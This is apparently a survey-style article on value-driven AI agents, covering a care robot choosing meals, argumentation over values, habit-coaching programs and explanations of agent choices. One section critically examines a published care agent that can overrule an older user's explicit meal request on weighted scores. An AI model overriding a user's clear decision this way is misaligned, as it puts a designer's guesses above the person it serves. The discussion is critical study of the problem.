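The solver took 0.23 seconds on average over ten runs to solve a version of the problem with 194 variables and 370 constraints. That is fast enough for choosing a meal, but the problem is large for a choice among only four meals, and Cranefield and colleagues left larger problems to future work. They ran the method only on the worked scenario, without users. Nobody has checked whether an older person would recognise her own priorities in these numbers, or whether the explanations that Winikoff later built on the same kind of tree would help her.

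### Can one number cover pizza and health?

The formula adds squared shortfalls in health to squared shortfalls in wealth, so it assumes the two are commensurable, as Tielman and colleagues' totals do. Even with targets, somebody has to decide that a shortfall of 40 in wealth is as bad as a shortfall of 40 in health. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still makes this assumption. It uses a weighted sum for a household agent run by a language model, with smaller gains for repeating similar actions.

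The main argument against a common scale is that a small improvement to one option can fail to settle a choice between two, even when neither seemed better before. Suppose Vera is offered a pizza and a frozen meal, and neither seems better to her. If they were equally good, taking a pound off the price of the pizza should make her prefer it. If she still has no preference, the meals were not equal, and since neither was better, no pair of scores can represent how they compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Joseph Raz's version, in which a person must choose between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, and a slightly better legal career would not settle the choice.

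Philosophers disagree about what the argument proves. Some think a full ranking exists and the person merely lacks information. John Broome and others think that "better" is a vague word, like "bald", so there may be no fact about whether one meal is better or the two are equal. Ruth Chang holds that two options can also be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Whichever view is right, the designer faces the same practical difficulty, because Vera may be unable to rank two meals and the robot will still rank one first.

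Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that the difficulty affects any program that maximises a single total, because such a total exists only if every pair of options is either ranked or tied. An alternative is Pareto optimisation, which rules out an option only if another is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. It rules out none of the four meals when applied to their full effects, because each meal does better than any other on at least one value. It rules out both pizzas when applied to the shortfalls, because desire has already reached its target and the frozen meal does better on the other three values. The mistake in the published example therefore doesn't depend on a common scale. Only the choice between the frozen meal, which is healthier, and toast, which is cheaper and more sustainable, requires weighing one value against another.

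Wang objects that the Pareto method doesn't distinguish hard choices from easy ones. It would keep two options on the list even if anyone would prefer the first, as long as the second was slightly better in some minor respect. *The Specification Trap* (2025) adds that a system still has to pick something from the list. It can weight the values after all, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person every time, which becomes impractical as decisions multiply. Asking every time is less of a problem for a robot that serves dinner to someone in the next room.

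### Arguing for a meal instead of scoring it

Another tradition treats the choice as a debate. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *States, Goals and Values*, build on a model called an action-based alternating transition system with values (AATS+V). It maps possible states of the world and the actions that lead from one state to another. Each transition has a label for every value: + if it promotes the value, − if it demotes it and = if it does neither.

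Arguments built from these labels have a fixed form: in the present circumstances, do this action, to reach that state, which will achieve a goal and promote a value. For Vera, one argument would be that she is hungry and the freezer is full, so the robot should heat the frozen meal, which will give her a proper dinner and promote her health. Objections come from a list of seventeen critical questions, such as whether the action also demotes some other value, whether there is another way to promote the same value, and whether the goal would really promote it. Vera's ranking of her values then determines which objections defeat which arguments.

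Labels that record only whether each number in the care agent's tree is positive or negative avoid the need for a common scale but discard a lot of information. Toast and local pizza get identical labels because both promote desire and sustainability and demote health and wealth. Someone who put wealth first would have no argument for choosing toast over the pizza, although toast costs 1 and the pizza costs 20. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018) describes a compromise in which an agent grades each action from −2 (violates a duty much) to 2 (satisfies it much) and justifies its choice by argument. On that scale, toast could score −1 for wealth and the pizza −2.

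Atkinson and Bench-Capon add rules for values that stop mattering above a threshold. In their example, a worker who already has enough money and leisure turns down overtime even if she ranks money above leisure, because more money no longer promotes anything she needs. The care agent treats Vera's desire for pizza the same way, with a level of 110 already counting as enough. The rules that produce the labels are also explicit and can differ from person to person, so Vera could accept the robot's ranking of her values and still dispute its rule that toast is bad for her.

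*CAVA* (McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) compares options by their order instead of by their scores. It connects each option to measurable features of the world, each feature to a value, and each value, directly or through broader values, to a single "root" at the top. The designer states which outcomes each value favours and, if possible, which values take priority at the root. An argument consists of an option, a feature and the chain of values leading up from that feature. One argument attacks another when their chains meet and the stated preferences do not favour the second argument. An argument is acceptable if it attacks every argument that attacks it.

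An option is "credulously" acceptable, meaning worth considering, if it has at least one acceptable argument. It is "sceptically" acceptable, and so the one to choose, if it matches every acceptable argument for any other option. The paper's running example is a garden sprinkler. Normally, watering the garden takes priority over saving water, so the sprinkler should come on. When it rains, the rain waters the garden and that priority no longer applies. Turning the sprinkler on is then still credulously acceptable, but leaving it off is sceptically acceptable because it satisfies both values.

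CAVA can be applied to Vera's dinner by giving each value one feature and using the numbers in the care agent's tree only to rank the meals. If health ranks above the other values, the frozen meal is the only acceptable choice. If wealth or sustainability comes first, the choice is toast. If desire comes first, the two pizzas tie, and the method does not use health or wealth to separate them, because arguments from desire defeat all the others. If the values are not ranked, all four meals are worth considering, but the method does not single one out. In that case, a robot that can talk has good reason to ask Vera what she would like.

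The ranking can also depend on context. A rule for birthdays could rank desire first, overriding the everyday ranking just as John's rule for rain overrides his general rule about umbrellas.

The drawback is that the top value overrides all the others. If health comes first, a meal that is healthier by a single point is chosen whatever its price, whereas the care agent would weigh the price. McKinlay and colleagues partly allow for this by letting designers rank particular outcomes, so that avoiding a very high price could take priority over a slight gain in health. But someone has to write each of these comparisons, and there may soon be as many of them as there were numbers. The method also has no software implementation yet. Even a correct ranking doesn't help if the robot fails to apply it, which is a real risk with planners run by language models. *RobotValues* (2026) found that such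 planners struggle to put a requested value first.

### When the robot overrules a wish

The care agent treats following Vera's decision as one of four values, so the other three can outweigh it. Suppose her other levels stay as they are in the published example, but the robot has ignored her wishes for so long that desire has fallen from 110 to 0. If all four values have equal salience, the frozen meal still wins, scoring 14,654 against 15,921 for local pizza (the lower score wins). She would get the pizza only if desire had about 1.75 times the salience of the other values. At the original level of 110, no salience would be high enough, because the program multiplies salience by the shortfall, which would be zero.

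The program also doesn't distinguish a request from a general preference. It labels pizza +20 whether Vera has just said "pizza, please" or merely tends to like it. It is reasonable to weigh a general preference against cost and health, but an explicit decision may need different treatment because Vera has already weighed these things in making it.

Paternalism means interfering with someone's freedom for their own benefit or protection. Some of it may be justified here. Health and thrift are Vera's values too, and a robot that served whatever she wanted each evening could work against things she has cared about all her life. She may have a prescribed diet, which Cranefield and colleagues list among the things the robot must consider. She may also have dementia and not remember that she had pizza yesterday. A robot that gave her wishes absolute priority could not take any of this into account.

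However, the fact that Vera values her health does not give anyone else the right to enforce it. People who value their health often eat pizza, and nobody stops them. The robot also overrules her using numbers guessed by a designer who has never met her, and she cannot correct them at the table. A cautious design could use the weighted total only when she leaves the choice to the robot, and carry out a clear request unless it would put her in danger. The robot could still tell her that there is a meal in the freezer.

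### What residents and carers said

Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, asked people in a Swiss nursing home about a similar conflict. Their robot would remind residents of therapy sessions and walk with them to the therapy room. The 23 participants were five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. In interviews, they described what mattered to them at each stage of the robot's task, then picked the three most important values from 14 cards. Two focus groups followed, and in one, residents saw a real robot demonstrate some of the interactions.

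The study identified 22 values, all 14 on the cards and eight others that emerged from what the participants said. Participants mentioned competence most often, followed by individuality (attention to each person's needs and preferences), trust and safety. They mentioned autonomy less often, which Zhong and Schmiedel attribute partly to the task, since autonomy came up mainly when participants discussed residents who refused therapy.

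The list shares little with the care agent's four values. It includes wellbeing and autonomy, which are close to health and following the user's decision, but not wealth or sustainability. The researchers had excluded environmental sustainability from the cards because they considered it irrelevant to the task. Many of the other values, such as courtesy, calmness and respect, concern how the robot behaves while it helps. The care agent's tree has labels for what Vera eats but none for conduct such as knocking before bringing in her meal.

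When a resident refused therapy, every group agreed that the resident's autonomy should take priority over the benefits of treatment. But all the groups except the residents wanted the robot to encourage the person before accepting the refusal. As one relative said, "It should motivate but not decide." Some relatives also thought the robot should politely show some authority, because residents might not follow its guidance otherwise.

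Opinions changed when the risk was more immediate. Some residents wanted to return to their rooms alone after therapy, but one caregiver objected that some of them cannot judge the danger and may have an accident or get lost: "In this case, safety comes first." Zhong and Schmiedel describe earlier research that agrees with this. Tom Sorell and Heather Draper proposed that robots for older people living at home should put autonomy above five other values, including safety and privacy. In focus groups in several countries, older people and carers supported that order except when safety was at risk.

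For Vera's meal, the difference between refusing therapy and walking back alone matters more than the exact weight given to health. Ordering pizza is like missing a therapy session because the harm is small and gradual, so most of the participants would probably have the robot suggest the frozen meal and then order the pizza. If she had trouble swallowing and could choke on the crust, ordering it would be more like allowing the unsafe walk. The care agent subtracts points from the same health level for both kinds of harm, so it can't apply one policy to gradual harm and another to immediate danger. Its designers could separate safety from health and treat a serious risk as a limit instead of subtracting points for it.

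The evidence for any such policy is still thin. Only five of the participants were residents, all from one home, and they were discussing a robot still being designed for a task unrelated to food. A robot could also easily misread the reason for a choice. One resident wanted to go back alone so as not to "burden" the robot too much. A program could wrongly record that choice as a sign that the resident valued independence.

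Zhong and Schmiedel suggest that the robot should negotiate with a resident who wants to walk back alone, accept the resident's decision, and then notify the staff so that they can step in if necessary. This leaves the choice to the resident and the judgement about danger to a person. It also conflicts with privacy, because residents may feel that the staff are watching them through the robot. When the robot notices that a resident is unwell, Zhong and Schmiedel suggest that it ask for consent before telling the staff. Vera's robot could do the same before reporting what she had for dinner.

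## Finding what to help with when someone wants to change a habit

Vera's robot had to weigh her request against other things she cared about. A habit coach usually starts from a wish that nobody disputes. When someone has decided to cycle to work, for example, the coach has to find out what would help them do it. They may already be keen but never able to find the key to their bicycle lock, in which case they need help keeping track of the key rather than encouragement.

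*What Can I Do to Help You?* (Tielman, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff, 2023) describes how a program can search for useful ways to help. Most coaching programs support a single kind of change, and their designers identify the usual obstacles in advance. A program that lets each user name the change has to identify them itself. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob both want to cycle to work. Alice normally takes the bus and could also walk, while Bob normally drives and his only alternative is the bicycle.

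### A diagram of the routine

The program starts from a behaviour diagram, a tree of the things a person might do. It resembles the two-level trees behind John's umbrella rules, but it can have more levels and represent alternatives. In an exclusive choice, the person does exactly one of the actions below it. For example, Bob gets to work either by bicycle or by car. In an inclusive choice, the person does one or more of them. For example, someone might exercise by running, swimming or both. Other activities consist of mandatory and optional parts. To cycle to work, Bob must get his bicycle keys and ride the route, and he may put on a raincoat.

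The program also needs a record of which actions in the diagram the person usually does. The person then marks some actions as "change" or "keep" and says which of these they want help with. "Change" means starting an action they don't do now or stopping one they do. The program may alter any unmarked action if it has to. At least one action must be marked "change", so the definition excludes someone who only wants help keeping up an existing habit.

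These records show only whether an action belongs to the usual routine, so the program can't distinguish cycling twice a week from cycling every day, even though Alice and Bob want to cycle "more often". Tielman and colleagues assume that users know their own routines and can describe them when asked. In *Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues*, Chen (2026) addresses how to get such information from users while the system is running.

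### The smallest repair

If the program only added cycling to Bob's routine, he would be both cycling and driving to work on the same trip. It therefore looks for further changes that make the routine workable again. In a workable routine, every choice has the right number of options, every activity has its mandatory parts, and no part occurs without the activity it belongs to (with one exception, explained below). The program keeps only the repairs in which every change is necessary.

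Bob's wish has one smallest repair. He stops driving, including on the driving route, gets his bicycle keys and rides the bicycle route. The repair does not include the raincoat because nothing requires it.

Other wishes have several possible repairs. If Bob had asked only to stop driving, he could either start cycling or stop going to work, and both routines would be workable. The "keep" mark lets him rule out repairs he doesn't want. If he marks going to work as "keep", only cycling remains. If no repair exists, perhaps because a user wants to cycle and drive on the same trip, the program can point out the conflict.

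### Three targets of support

The program can support the desired change directly, for example by motivating Bob to cycle. It can also help indirectly with a cause or a possible obstacle.

A cause is a change, or a set of changes, that forces the desired change. If Bob keeps going to work, giving up the car leaves him only the bicycle. Hiding his car keys would have the same effect.

If the desired change requires another change, that other change is a possible obstacle. Bob can't cycle without his bicycle keys, so trouble finding them would keep him from cycling. This is only a possible obstacle because the diagram shows that he needs the keys but not whether he ever loses them.

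The same change can be both a cause and a possible obstacle. Giving up the car forces Bob to cycle, and he can't cycle without giving it up. For Alice, giving up the bus is not a cause, because she might walk instead. It is still a possible obstacle by the paper's definitions, since she can't cycle and take the bus on the same trip. The program may therefore offer to help her give up the bus, even though this may not lead her to cycle. If she tells the program that she doesn't want to start walking, giving up the bus becomes a cause, because "keep" also applies to things a person doesn't do now.

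The bicycle keys are the exception mentioned above. Tielman and colleagues call an action ambiguous if it can also occur outside the activity in the diagram. If Alice rides the route to work, she is cycling to work, so helping her learn the way supports a cause. But she might pick up her keys while tidying the house, so helping her find them removes a possible obstacle without making her cycle.

The designer has to apply this label with care. If nobody marks the raincoat as ambiguous, putting it on counts as a cause of cycling under the definitions. The program might then try to get Bob out of his car by urging him to wear a raincoat.

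A cause can also guarantee the change but remove other good habits. Suppose someone runs and does yoga, and wants to start swimming while continuing to exercise. Dropping only one activity would not force them to swim, but dropping both would. Tielman and colleagues use an abstract version of this case to explain why a cause may need several changes at once. Dropping both would be poor advice, since the person would lose two good habits to gain one.

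They prove that a repaired routine always carries out the desired changes, and that a cause or a possible obstacle never makes those changes impossible. They also implemented the definitions in Prolog, a logic programming language, and published the program with the survey materials in *Dataset belonging to the paper*.

### What people thought would help

These definitions rest on logic, and people who want to change a habit may have other ideas about what would help. Tielman and colleagues therefore surveyed 120 people recruited online. Each person saw six of 22 short scenarios, each with a diagram, and ticked the other changes they thought could indirectly help with the main one.

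Their answers varied widely, with an average of 5.14 different combinations of changes per scenario. The researchers counted a consensus if the most common answer led the next by at least 10%, which is only three or four people out of the roughly 33 per scenario. Even so, only half the scenarios reached consensus: six of the seven exclusive choices, five of the eight inclusive choices and none of the seven activities with parts. The consensus answers always included every possible obstacle but sometimes left out a cause.

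Survey respondents may have disagreed about activities with parts because of the diagram, which leaves out the natural order that the parts often have. Respondents also weren't told which actions were ambiguous. Since there is no typical answer, a coach could ask each user which parts cause trouble.

In the second half of the survey, people rated four packages of extra help in three more scenarios, one of each kind, on a scale where 0 was neutral.

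| Extra help offered | Exclusive choice | Inclusive choice | Activity with parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible obstacles | 6.00 | 6.26 | 6.70 |
| Causes | −0.48 | 5.90 | 5.98 |
| Both | 1.26 | 7.45 | 7.86 |
| Neither | 1.66 | 0.46 | 0.66 |

Help with obstacles scored well in every case. Help with causes scored well except in the exclusive choice, where its score did not differ significantly from neutral. In that case, adding help with causes to help with obstacles lowered the score from 6 to 1.26.

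The scenario explains much of the low score. The cause in it was to stop the larger activity, much as someone could stop driving to work by no longer going to work, and people understandably saw no help in that. The score therefore counts against one absurd cause and does not measure what people would think of sensible ones, such as Bob giving up his car. The survey also asked only for opinions about imagined situations, so it could not show whether any of this help would change a habit.

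### A repair drawn from Grice

To exclude such causes, Tielman and colleagues used one of the unstated rules that the philosopher Paul Grice said people follow in conversation: give as much information as the listener needs and no more. (They call this the maxim of "quality", but Grice called it the maxim of quantity and used "quality" for the rule about truthfulness.) Someone who meant to give up work would say so. If they say only that they want to stop driving to work, they imply that they still intend to get there.

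The adjusted program makes this assumption explicit. When a user wants to stop one option in a choice and has said nothing about the activity above it, the program marks that activity as "keep". The printed formula mistakenly checks whether the option itself is a choice, but according to the text, it should check the activity above. In the paper's example, the option is driving to work, which is an activity with parts rather than a choice, so the printed formula would leave out the "keep" mark.

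The adjustment also applies only when someone wants to stop doing something. Bob wants to start cycling, so the program adds no mark for him. Giving up the car doesn't count as a cause of cycling unless he says he will keep going to work.

This assumption is sometimes wrong. Suppose someone who drinks only at the pub wants to stop, and the diagram shows drinking at home as the alternative but doesn't include why the person wants to leave the pub. The adjusted program marks drinking as something to keep, so the smallest repair is for the person to start drinking at home. Because every workable routine requires this, the program lists it as a possible obstacle and offers to help the person do it.

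### Where values are missing

A milder example comes from the survey, in a scenario where a person visits a cousin every weekend by taxi and wants to stop taking taxis to save money. They could cycle or take the bus instead. The two options are equivalent in the diagram, but respondents preferred help with starting to cycle. Tielman and colleagues suggest that respondents probably reasoned that cycling was cheaper than the bus, and acknowledge that the framework can't represent this.

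The missing information is a link between an action and a value, the same kind of record that produced John's umbrella rules. If cycling promotes thrift more than the bus does, the program can prefer the repair that includes cycling. A link between drinking and health would count against helping the former pub-goer to drink at home. The 2023 framework has no way to represent such links. The paper mentions values only as a possible way of working out what someone wants to change.

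Values could also help the program choose among forms of support. In the following example, which is not from the paper and uses invented numbers, Bob gives independence a weight of 3, punctuality 2 and thrift 1. The help in every row is meant to get him cycling. The scores cover only the effects of the help, because the benefits of cycling itself would add the same amount to each total.

| Support for Bob | Target | Independence | Punctuality | Thrift | Weighted total |
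|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practise the route on a Sunday | Riding the route | +1 | +1 | 0 | +5 |
| Put up a hook for the bicycle keys | Getting the keys | 0 | +1 | 0 | +2 |
| Give up his parking permit | Giving up the car | −1 | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| Ask a friend to hide the car keys | Giving up the car | −2 | −1 | 0 | −8 |

The practice ride ranks first. For someone who gave thrift a weight of 4 and the other two values a weight of 1, giving up the permit would score +11 and the ride +2. Hiding the keys scores badly for both people, although in the diagram it is as good a cause as giving up the permit. Unless Bob asked for it himself, hiding the keys also raises the problem of acting against a person's wishes, as with Vera's pizza.

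These totals, like the earlier weighted sums, rely on a common scale for all three values. They also show only which help Bob would welcome, so the program still has to find out what is holding him back. If he already knows the route and keeps losing his keys, the practice ride won't help, however well it fits his values.

### Matching the help to the obstacle

Tielman and colleagues leave this step to future work and point to the research of the psychologist Susan Michie. In *The behaviour change wheel*, Michie, van Stralen and West (2011) compared 19 existing schemes for classifying ways to change behaviour, found none that covered everything, and combined them into one. The new scheme centres on a model in which three conditions produce behaviour. Capability is the person's physical and mental capacity for the activity, including knowledge and skills. Opportunity is everything outside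 the person that makes the activity possible or prompts it. Motivation covers habits and emotions as well as deliberate decisions. One of the model's two sources was criminal law, where a prosecutor has to show means, opportunity and motive.

Michie and colleagues arranged nine functions of help around these conditions. The functions include education, persuasion, training and changing the surroundings. Public Health England's guide *Achieving behaviour change* compares the conditions to a combination lock, which stays shut if a single number is wrong. It suggests starting by asking whether the person knows how to carry out the behaviour, has the time and equipment for it, and finds it more attractive than the alternatives. For Bob, the answers might lead to the following help.

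| What holds Bob back | What is missing | Help that fits |
|---|---|---|
| He thinks of the bicycle only once he is in the car | Capability (memory) | Remind him before he leaves the house |
| He knows only the main road | Capability (knowledge) | Show him a quieter route |
| His bicycle has a flat tyre | Opportunity | Arrange a repair |
| He prefers the warm car | Motivation | Talk about what he hoped to gain, or find him a companion for the ride |

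The behaviour diagram shows which actions might need support, such as getting the keys or giving up the car, and the wheel helps to choose the kind of support for each one. Bob may need a reminder about his keys but persuasion to give up his car, so a single diagnosis for "cycling to work" would be too broad.

Reminders are hard to classify. *Sleepless Nights, Sugary Days* (2025), which tests coaching programs on simulated users, lists memory under capability. But Michie and colleagues give on-screen prompts as an example of changing the surroundings, and the guide's table matches that function only to opportunity and motivation. The guide describes the table as indicative, but a program that followed it mechanically might never remind a forgetful user unless its designer also classed reminders as "enablement", the broad function for reducing barriers.

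A diagnosis also rarely leads to only one form of help. Atkins and Michie (2015), in *Designing interventions to change eating behaviours*, give the example of adults who don't make healthy eating a priority at work. This is a problem of conscious motivation, for which the wheel's options are education, persuasion, incentives or coercion. Designers then choose by six criteria, including cost, side effects and whether the help would be acceptable to the people receiving it. A personal assistant could use the user's values to judge acceptability. Bob might accept a small reward for each ride but resent a fine for each drive, although both address the same lack of motivation.

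The evidence for the wheel is mainly that people can use it consistently. Two of its creators independently classified the parts of an English tobacco strategy and agreed on 88% of them. They agreed on 79% for guidance on obesity. This agreement doesn't show that help chosen with the wheel works better. Michie and colleagues thought the most important test was whether the wheel offers a more efficient way to choose help likely to suit the behaviour, the setting and the people. In 2015, Atkins and Michie wrote that there were still few examples of effective programmes designed with it.

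The wheel does help show what designers tend to overlook. *Efficacy of behavioural interventions for transport behaviour change* applied it to 13 studies of attempts to change how people travel. Most targeted knowledge or conscious motivation, and very few targeted opportunity. Leaflets and encouragement would not have helped Bob, who needed his tyre fixed. Among the simulated users in *Sleepless Nights, Sugary Days*, only 37% of the barriers concerned motivation. The rest concerned capability or opportunity, such as cost, lack of equipment or unsupportive friends.

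### Coaching systems that try to match

*PhysB* (Moore, Al‑Tamimi and Lazuras, 2026) describes a design for a chatbot that makes this match for each user, in this case teenagers who want to be more active. The user describes in their own words what stops them. The program identifies the barrier, classifies it under capability, opportunity or motivation, and selects a function from the wheel and then a specific technique. If a conversation can't solve the problem, for instance because there is nowhere nearby to play, the chatbot should refer the user to a local club or another person.

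Their prototype, Phyllis, recognises 56 barriers and scored 80% on a standard measure of classification accuracy, though it fully supports only two of them, lack of confidence and lack of motivation. Forty-six children aged 11 to 13 tried it and found it helpful and likeable, but the trial did not establish whether they became more active. Moore and colleagues describe the framework as a starting point that still needs testing. Its classification is also too narrow for Alice and Bob's problem, because it starts from a barrier the user can already name and has no diagram to search for others.

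In other systems, designers match the help to possible needs before anyone uses it. *Digital twin–supported behavioral intention in mothers of young children* describes chat-based feedback with different parts designed to address capability, opportunity and motivation. Simple food advice, for example, was meant to improve capability, and an easy way of logging meals was meant to improve opportunity. This ensures that the system addresses all three conditions, but a mother who needs help with only one of them still gets all the feedback.

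A program could instead learn from users' reactions which technique to use. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this for four weeks with 54 people, mostly students, who received daily messages about exercise. Each message used one of four techniques: having people track their activity, stressing the benefits of exercise, stressing the harms of inactivity, or comparing people with others. The technique was chosen at random, by a language model, or by a learning algorithm that used earlier ratings. Some messages came from fixed templates, and the language model wrote the others.

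People rated the language model's messages as more helpful than the templates, but letting the algorithm choose the technique did not raise the ratings. The ratings seemed to depend on whether the message acknowledged what the person had written that day. The language model relied heavily on a single technique when it could choose freely. Ratings may be a poor measure of how well a technique matches the obstacle, because a sympathetic reply may score highly without addressing it. The result doesn't settle whether matching is worthwhile, since all four techniques were messages and none could have solved a practical problem such as a broken bicycle or a lost key.

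Users can now also design the help themselves. In *Vibe Interventions*, Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues (2026) asked 300 people to choose features for an app that would help them walk more, eat better or spend less time on their screens. A language model then built the app on the spot for four-fifths of them. The apps mostly ended up with the same features: reminders, activity feedback and self-monitoring. Apps felt more like people's own when the model was given information about their interests than when it built otherwise similar apps without it. But none of the generated versions did detectably better than a standard tracker on the outcomes the researchers had specified in advance.

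Half of the people with generated apps could ask for revisions, and they most often asked for another feature. Those who made more revisions were less satisfied, perhaps because people who disliked their app kept trying to fix it. Participants also found it hard to describe the changes they wanted. The behaviour diagram could make this easier by giving them specific actions to consider, such as getting the keys or giving up the car, before they choose between a reminder and a progress chart.

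## Explaining a choice by what was preferred

Bob might have wanted the coach to find him a companion for the ride, but it sent him a reminder instead. If he asks why, the coach needs an answer that he can understand and, if necessary, correct. In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues developed a way to produce such answers from a goal-plan tree. They modelled the answers on how people explain their own deliberate acts.

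### The reasons people give

People explain deliberate acts differently from things that happen to them. In *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*, Malle, Knobe and Nelson give two sentences about a student, Anne: she studied all night because she wanted to do well, and she was nervous because she wanted to do well. Wanting to do well is Anne's reason for studying, because she considered it and chose to study, but it is only a cause of her nervousness, because nobody chooses to be nervous.

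*F.EX A Coding Scheme for Folk Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, 2000) divides reasons into three types. A desire is something that can be fulfilled, and a belief is something that can be true or false. A valuing, such as liking the music or enjoying skiing, is neither. Suppose a woman walks past two cafés to reach a third. She may want a proper cappuccino (a desire), think the third café makes the best one (a belief), or enjoy the place (a valuing).

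Winikoff and colleagues use the term more narrowly, to mean a preference between the options in a tree. This preference need not be tied to a value. For example, a designer can set a program to prefer the kitchen's coffee to the shop's without recording that the reason is thrift. The program can then report the preference but not the value behind it.

Malle also holds that something counts as a person's reason only if the person was at least dimly aware of it when deciding. If Anne clapped automatically because everyone else did, their clapping caused hers but was not her reason. The equivalent condition for a program is that whatever it cites as a reason must have played a part in the choice.

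### Building an answer from the tree

*Why Bad Coffee?* uses the example of Jo, an academic visiting another university. He can get poor free coffee from the kitchen, get decent free coffee from Ann's office, or buy very good coffee from a shop. Each branch of the tree has a condition, such as having money, and labels for quality, price and distance. The program also records the actions taken.

When someone asks "why did you do X?", the program first checks that X happened. If it did, the program collects up to six kinds of material.

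| Part of the answer | How the program finds it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions that held | Looks up what X and the chosen branch required | I had money |
| Options ruled out | Lists the branches whose conditions were false | Ann was not in her office |
| Options less preferred | Lists the branches that were open but not chosen | I preferred the shop's coffee to the kitchen's |
| The goal | Goes up the tree from X | I wanted coffee from the shop |
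| Preparation (a "link") | Finds a later action that needed X | I had to pay before I could get the coffee |
| Failed attempts | Finds branches that were tried without success | I tried Ann's office first |

The program leaves out any goal that only offers a choice between branches. For example, "I wanted coffee" adds nothing to "I wanted coffee from the shop".

Suppose Jo starts near the shop with money, all three options are open, and quality matters most to him. He buys a coffee, and someone asks why he paid at the shop. The condition for that branch was having money. No option was ruled out and no attempt failed, so those parts of the answer are empty. The program therefore has to explain why the shop was better than both alternatives, and the shop's coffee is labelled the best. It then adds the link and the goal. In ordinary English rather than the program's labels, the answer is: "I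 had money, the shop has the best coffee and quality matters most, I needed to pay to get the coffee, and I wanted coffee from the shop."

If Ann had been out from the start, the answer would include her absence and compare the shop only with the kitchen. If she had left for a meeting while Jo was walking to her office, he would have failed to get coffee there and gone on to the shop. The answer would then be that he had money, preferred good coffee to bad, and had tried Ann's machine without success.

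How the program words a preference depends on how it ranks the labels, and one version is misleading. When quality and price matter equally and distance matters less, the program explains that the shop is closer than the other two places and has better coffee. Both points are true, but the explanation omits the shop's one disadvantage, that it is the only option that costs money. If Jo chooses the kitchen although quality is his top priority, the explanation does include the disadvantage, stating that the coffee was worse but cheaper and closer. Someone checking whether price received enough weight needs an explanation that includes disadvantages.

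Without value labels, a valuing contains very little information. Under the rules in Winikoff's 2026 paper, the program reports a preference whenever it chose one option while another was open. A program that picked the shop at random would report the same preference as one that compared all three coffees. Winikoff notes that designers can add value labels to the tree to explain why one option was preferred.

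### What people liked in two surveys

Winikoff and colleagues first tested the coffee explanations on 109 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read that Jo had chosen the office, the shop or the kitchen, and ranked five explanations. The explanations for the office were as follows.

| What it contained | Explanation |
|---|---|
| General valuing and a belief | This is the best possible coffee available, and I had no money |
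| General valuing | This is the best possible coffee available |
| Specific valuing | This coffee is better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's |
| Beliefs | I had no money, and Ann was in her room |
| Goal and a belief | I wanted coffee, and Ann was in her room |

The first and third explanations did best overall. The fifth follows an earlier method by Maaike Harbers, which gives a goal and the beliefs that made the action possible but does not compare the options.

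Winikoff and colleagues conclude that valuings help make an explanation effective. However, the general valuing alone came last in two of the three groups. The exception was the group whose Jo had gone to the shop, where the coffee really was the best available. A valuing therefore seems to need either a specific comparison or a relevant fact. In the shop and kitchen groups, people ranked the valuing with a belief above the specific valuing alone. The researchers took this as a sign that valuings are not enough by themselves, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the evidence is weak. People may also want different explanations from a machine than from a person like Jo.

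In the second survey, from *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023), 74 people imagined having a phone assistant called SAM that acts without being asked. SAM has information on how its user gets home (on foot, by bicycle or by bus). One day it buys a bus ticket. The user, who usually walks or cycles, is surprised and presses a "please explain" button.

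People ranked five answers built from different combinations of beliefs, valuings, desires and links. They liked the answer with beliefs and valuings best. The answers with all four components and with only valuings came next, with no significant difference between them. The two answers without valuings came last. Winikoff and Sidorenko then estimated how much each component changed the odds that people would prefer an answer.

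| Component | SAM's reason, paraphrased | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Valuing | The bus is faster than walking, and I believe speed matters most to you | Multiplied by 11 |
| Belief | No bicycle was available, and there was money for the bus | Multiplied by 2.3 |
| Desire | I wanted you to be able to catch the bus | Multiplied by 1.7 |
| Link | You needed a ticket to take the bus | Multiplied by 0.3 |

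The figure for valuings may be too high. Two of the five answers differed only in that one included the valuing, and their scores in the study imply a factor of about 4.7, which would still make valuings the most popular component. The figure for links is hard to interpret because links appeared only in the longest answer, and people may have disliked its length rather than the links.

The most popular explanation was longer than two of the others, and the two least popular both lacked valuings. Winikoff and Sidorenko therefore advise against limiting an explanation to a single belief or desire, as some earlier systems did. They recruited participants through business-school lectures, student email lists and social media, and none had used SAM. The survey measured which explanation participants preferred in one hypothetical case, involving a surprising bus ticket.

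### Why this instead of that?

Bob probably wants to know why his coach sent a reminder instead of finding him a companion, not just why it sent a reminder. This is a contrastive question, about why a program did one thing (the fact) instead of another (the foil). In the 2026 paper, Winikoff extended the method to answer such questions. The program still explains the fact, but it leaves out anything that does not help explain why it rejected the foil.

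In his coffee example, an agent picks up its own staff card, goes to the kitchen and gets a coffee. It has money and could have borrowed a colleague's card, but Ann is out. The full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six factors:

1. I wanted coffee from the kitchen.
2. I had my own card.
3. A staff card was available.
4. Ann was not in her office.
5. I preferred using my own card to borrowing one.
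6. I preferred the kitchen to the shop.

If the question is "why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?", the program finds the lowest point in the tree that has both actions below it, which is the step of getting a staff card. Either card would have led to the kitchen, so the goal of kitchen coffee, the availability of a card, Ann's absence and the comparison with the shop cannot explain the choice. The filter removes those four factors and leaves the second and fifth, which are that I had my own card and that I preferred using it.

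The filter also removes the conditions for earlier actions. Winikoff justifies this with Grice's rules of conversation, which Tielman and colleagues also used for their habit coach. Someone who asks about the card implies that it was the first thing that surprised them, so the program treats everything before it as accepted.

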